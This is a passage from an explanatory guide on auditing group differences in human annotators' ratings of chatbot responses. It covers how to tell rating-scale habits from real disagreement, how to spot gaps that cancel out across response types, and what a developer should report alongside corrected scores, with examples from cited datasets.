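| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Scale use could explain the whole gap only if it differed four times as much on chatbot responses as on the anchors. The developer can judge how likely that is by testing anchors closer to the real task. If the gap is 0.2 for circles and 0.3 for stories about chatbot users, scale use alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.8. If the gap rises from 0.2 for circles to 0.6 for the stories, the developer should make no claim about opinions yet. The first row covers the opposite mistake, which can occur when the groups disagree about the anchors themselves.

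A second question on the same scale can provide another check. Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful each image was to the rater and how harmful other people would find it:

| Average score from 0 to 4 | Black raters | White raters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to you | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Harm to others | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.20 |

A habit of choosing higher numbers would raise the answers to both questions by the same amount, so it can't explain why the gap is more than twice as wide for personal harm. The bottom of the scale can't explain it either, since it would narrow the gap most where scores are lowest. At least part of the 0.43 therefore seems to reflect how harmful the images were to the people looking at them, but centring the scores would have removed the whole 0.43.

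#### Gaps that cancel out

The average gap between two groups can be zero even if they disagree sharply. If older raters give jokes about religion a 2 and jokes about politics a 4, and younger raters do the reverse, both groups average 3 and the table above would show no gap. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that disagreement between groups of annotators runs in different directions for different comments, and warns against pooling a whole dataset to make up for having few ratings per comment. The developer should therefore repeat the audit for each kind of response that has enough ratings.

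### What to report

Someone who receives only the corrected scores can't repeat any of this. A developer who publishes a dataset, or passes it to another team, should include:

- **The original scores**, with an identifier for each rater. They should include the scores of raters whom the developer removed, as Rastogi and colleagues' dataset does, and the reason for each removal.
- **The source of the standard.** This means the instructions, the test questions and their expected answers, any training, and who wrote or approved them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) similarly recommends that dataset creators state what limits they placed on acceptable disagreement and why they discarded data.
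- **The amount that the correction removed from each group**, with its uncertainty. In the audit, centring lowered the older raters' scores by 0.4 and raised the younger raters' by 0.4, while the anchors supported changes of only 0.1.
- **The main results with and without the correction**, such as which chatbot won and what share of each group found it acceptable.

*VEATIC* (2023), a dataset in which people tracked emotions in videos, reports a comparison of this last kind. One annotator's ratings agreed only weakly with everyone else's, so the researchers computed the consensus with and without that person. The two versions had a correlation of 0.999, and the researchers kept the annotator to avoid losing a legitimate alternative view. Correlation misses a change that moves all the scores up or down together, so the averages are worth comparing too. If the two versions lead to different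 decisions, the developer should publish both and say which standard the final choice relied on.
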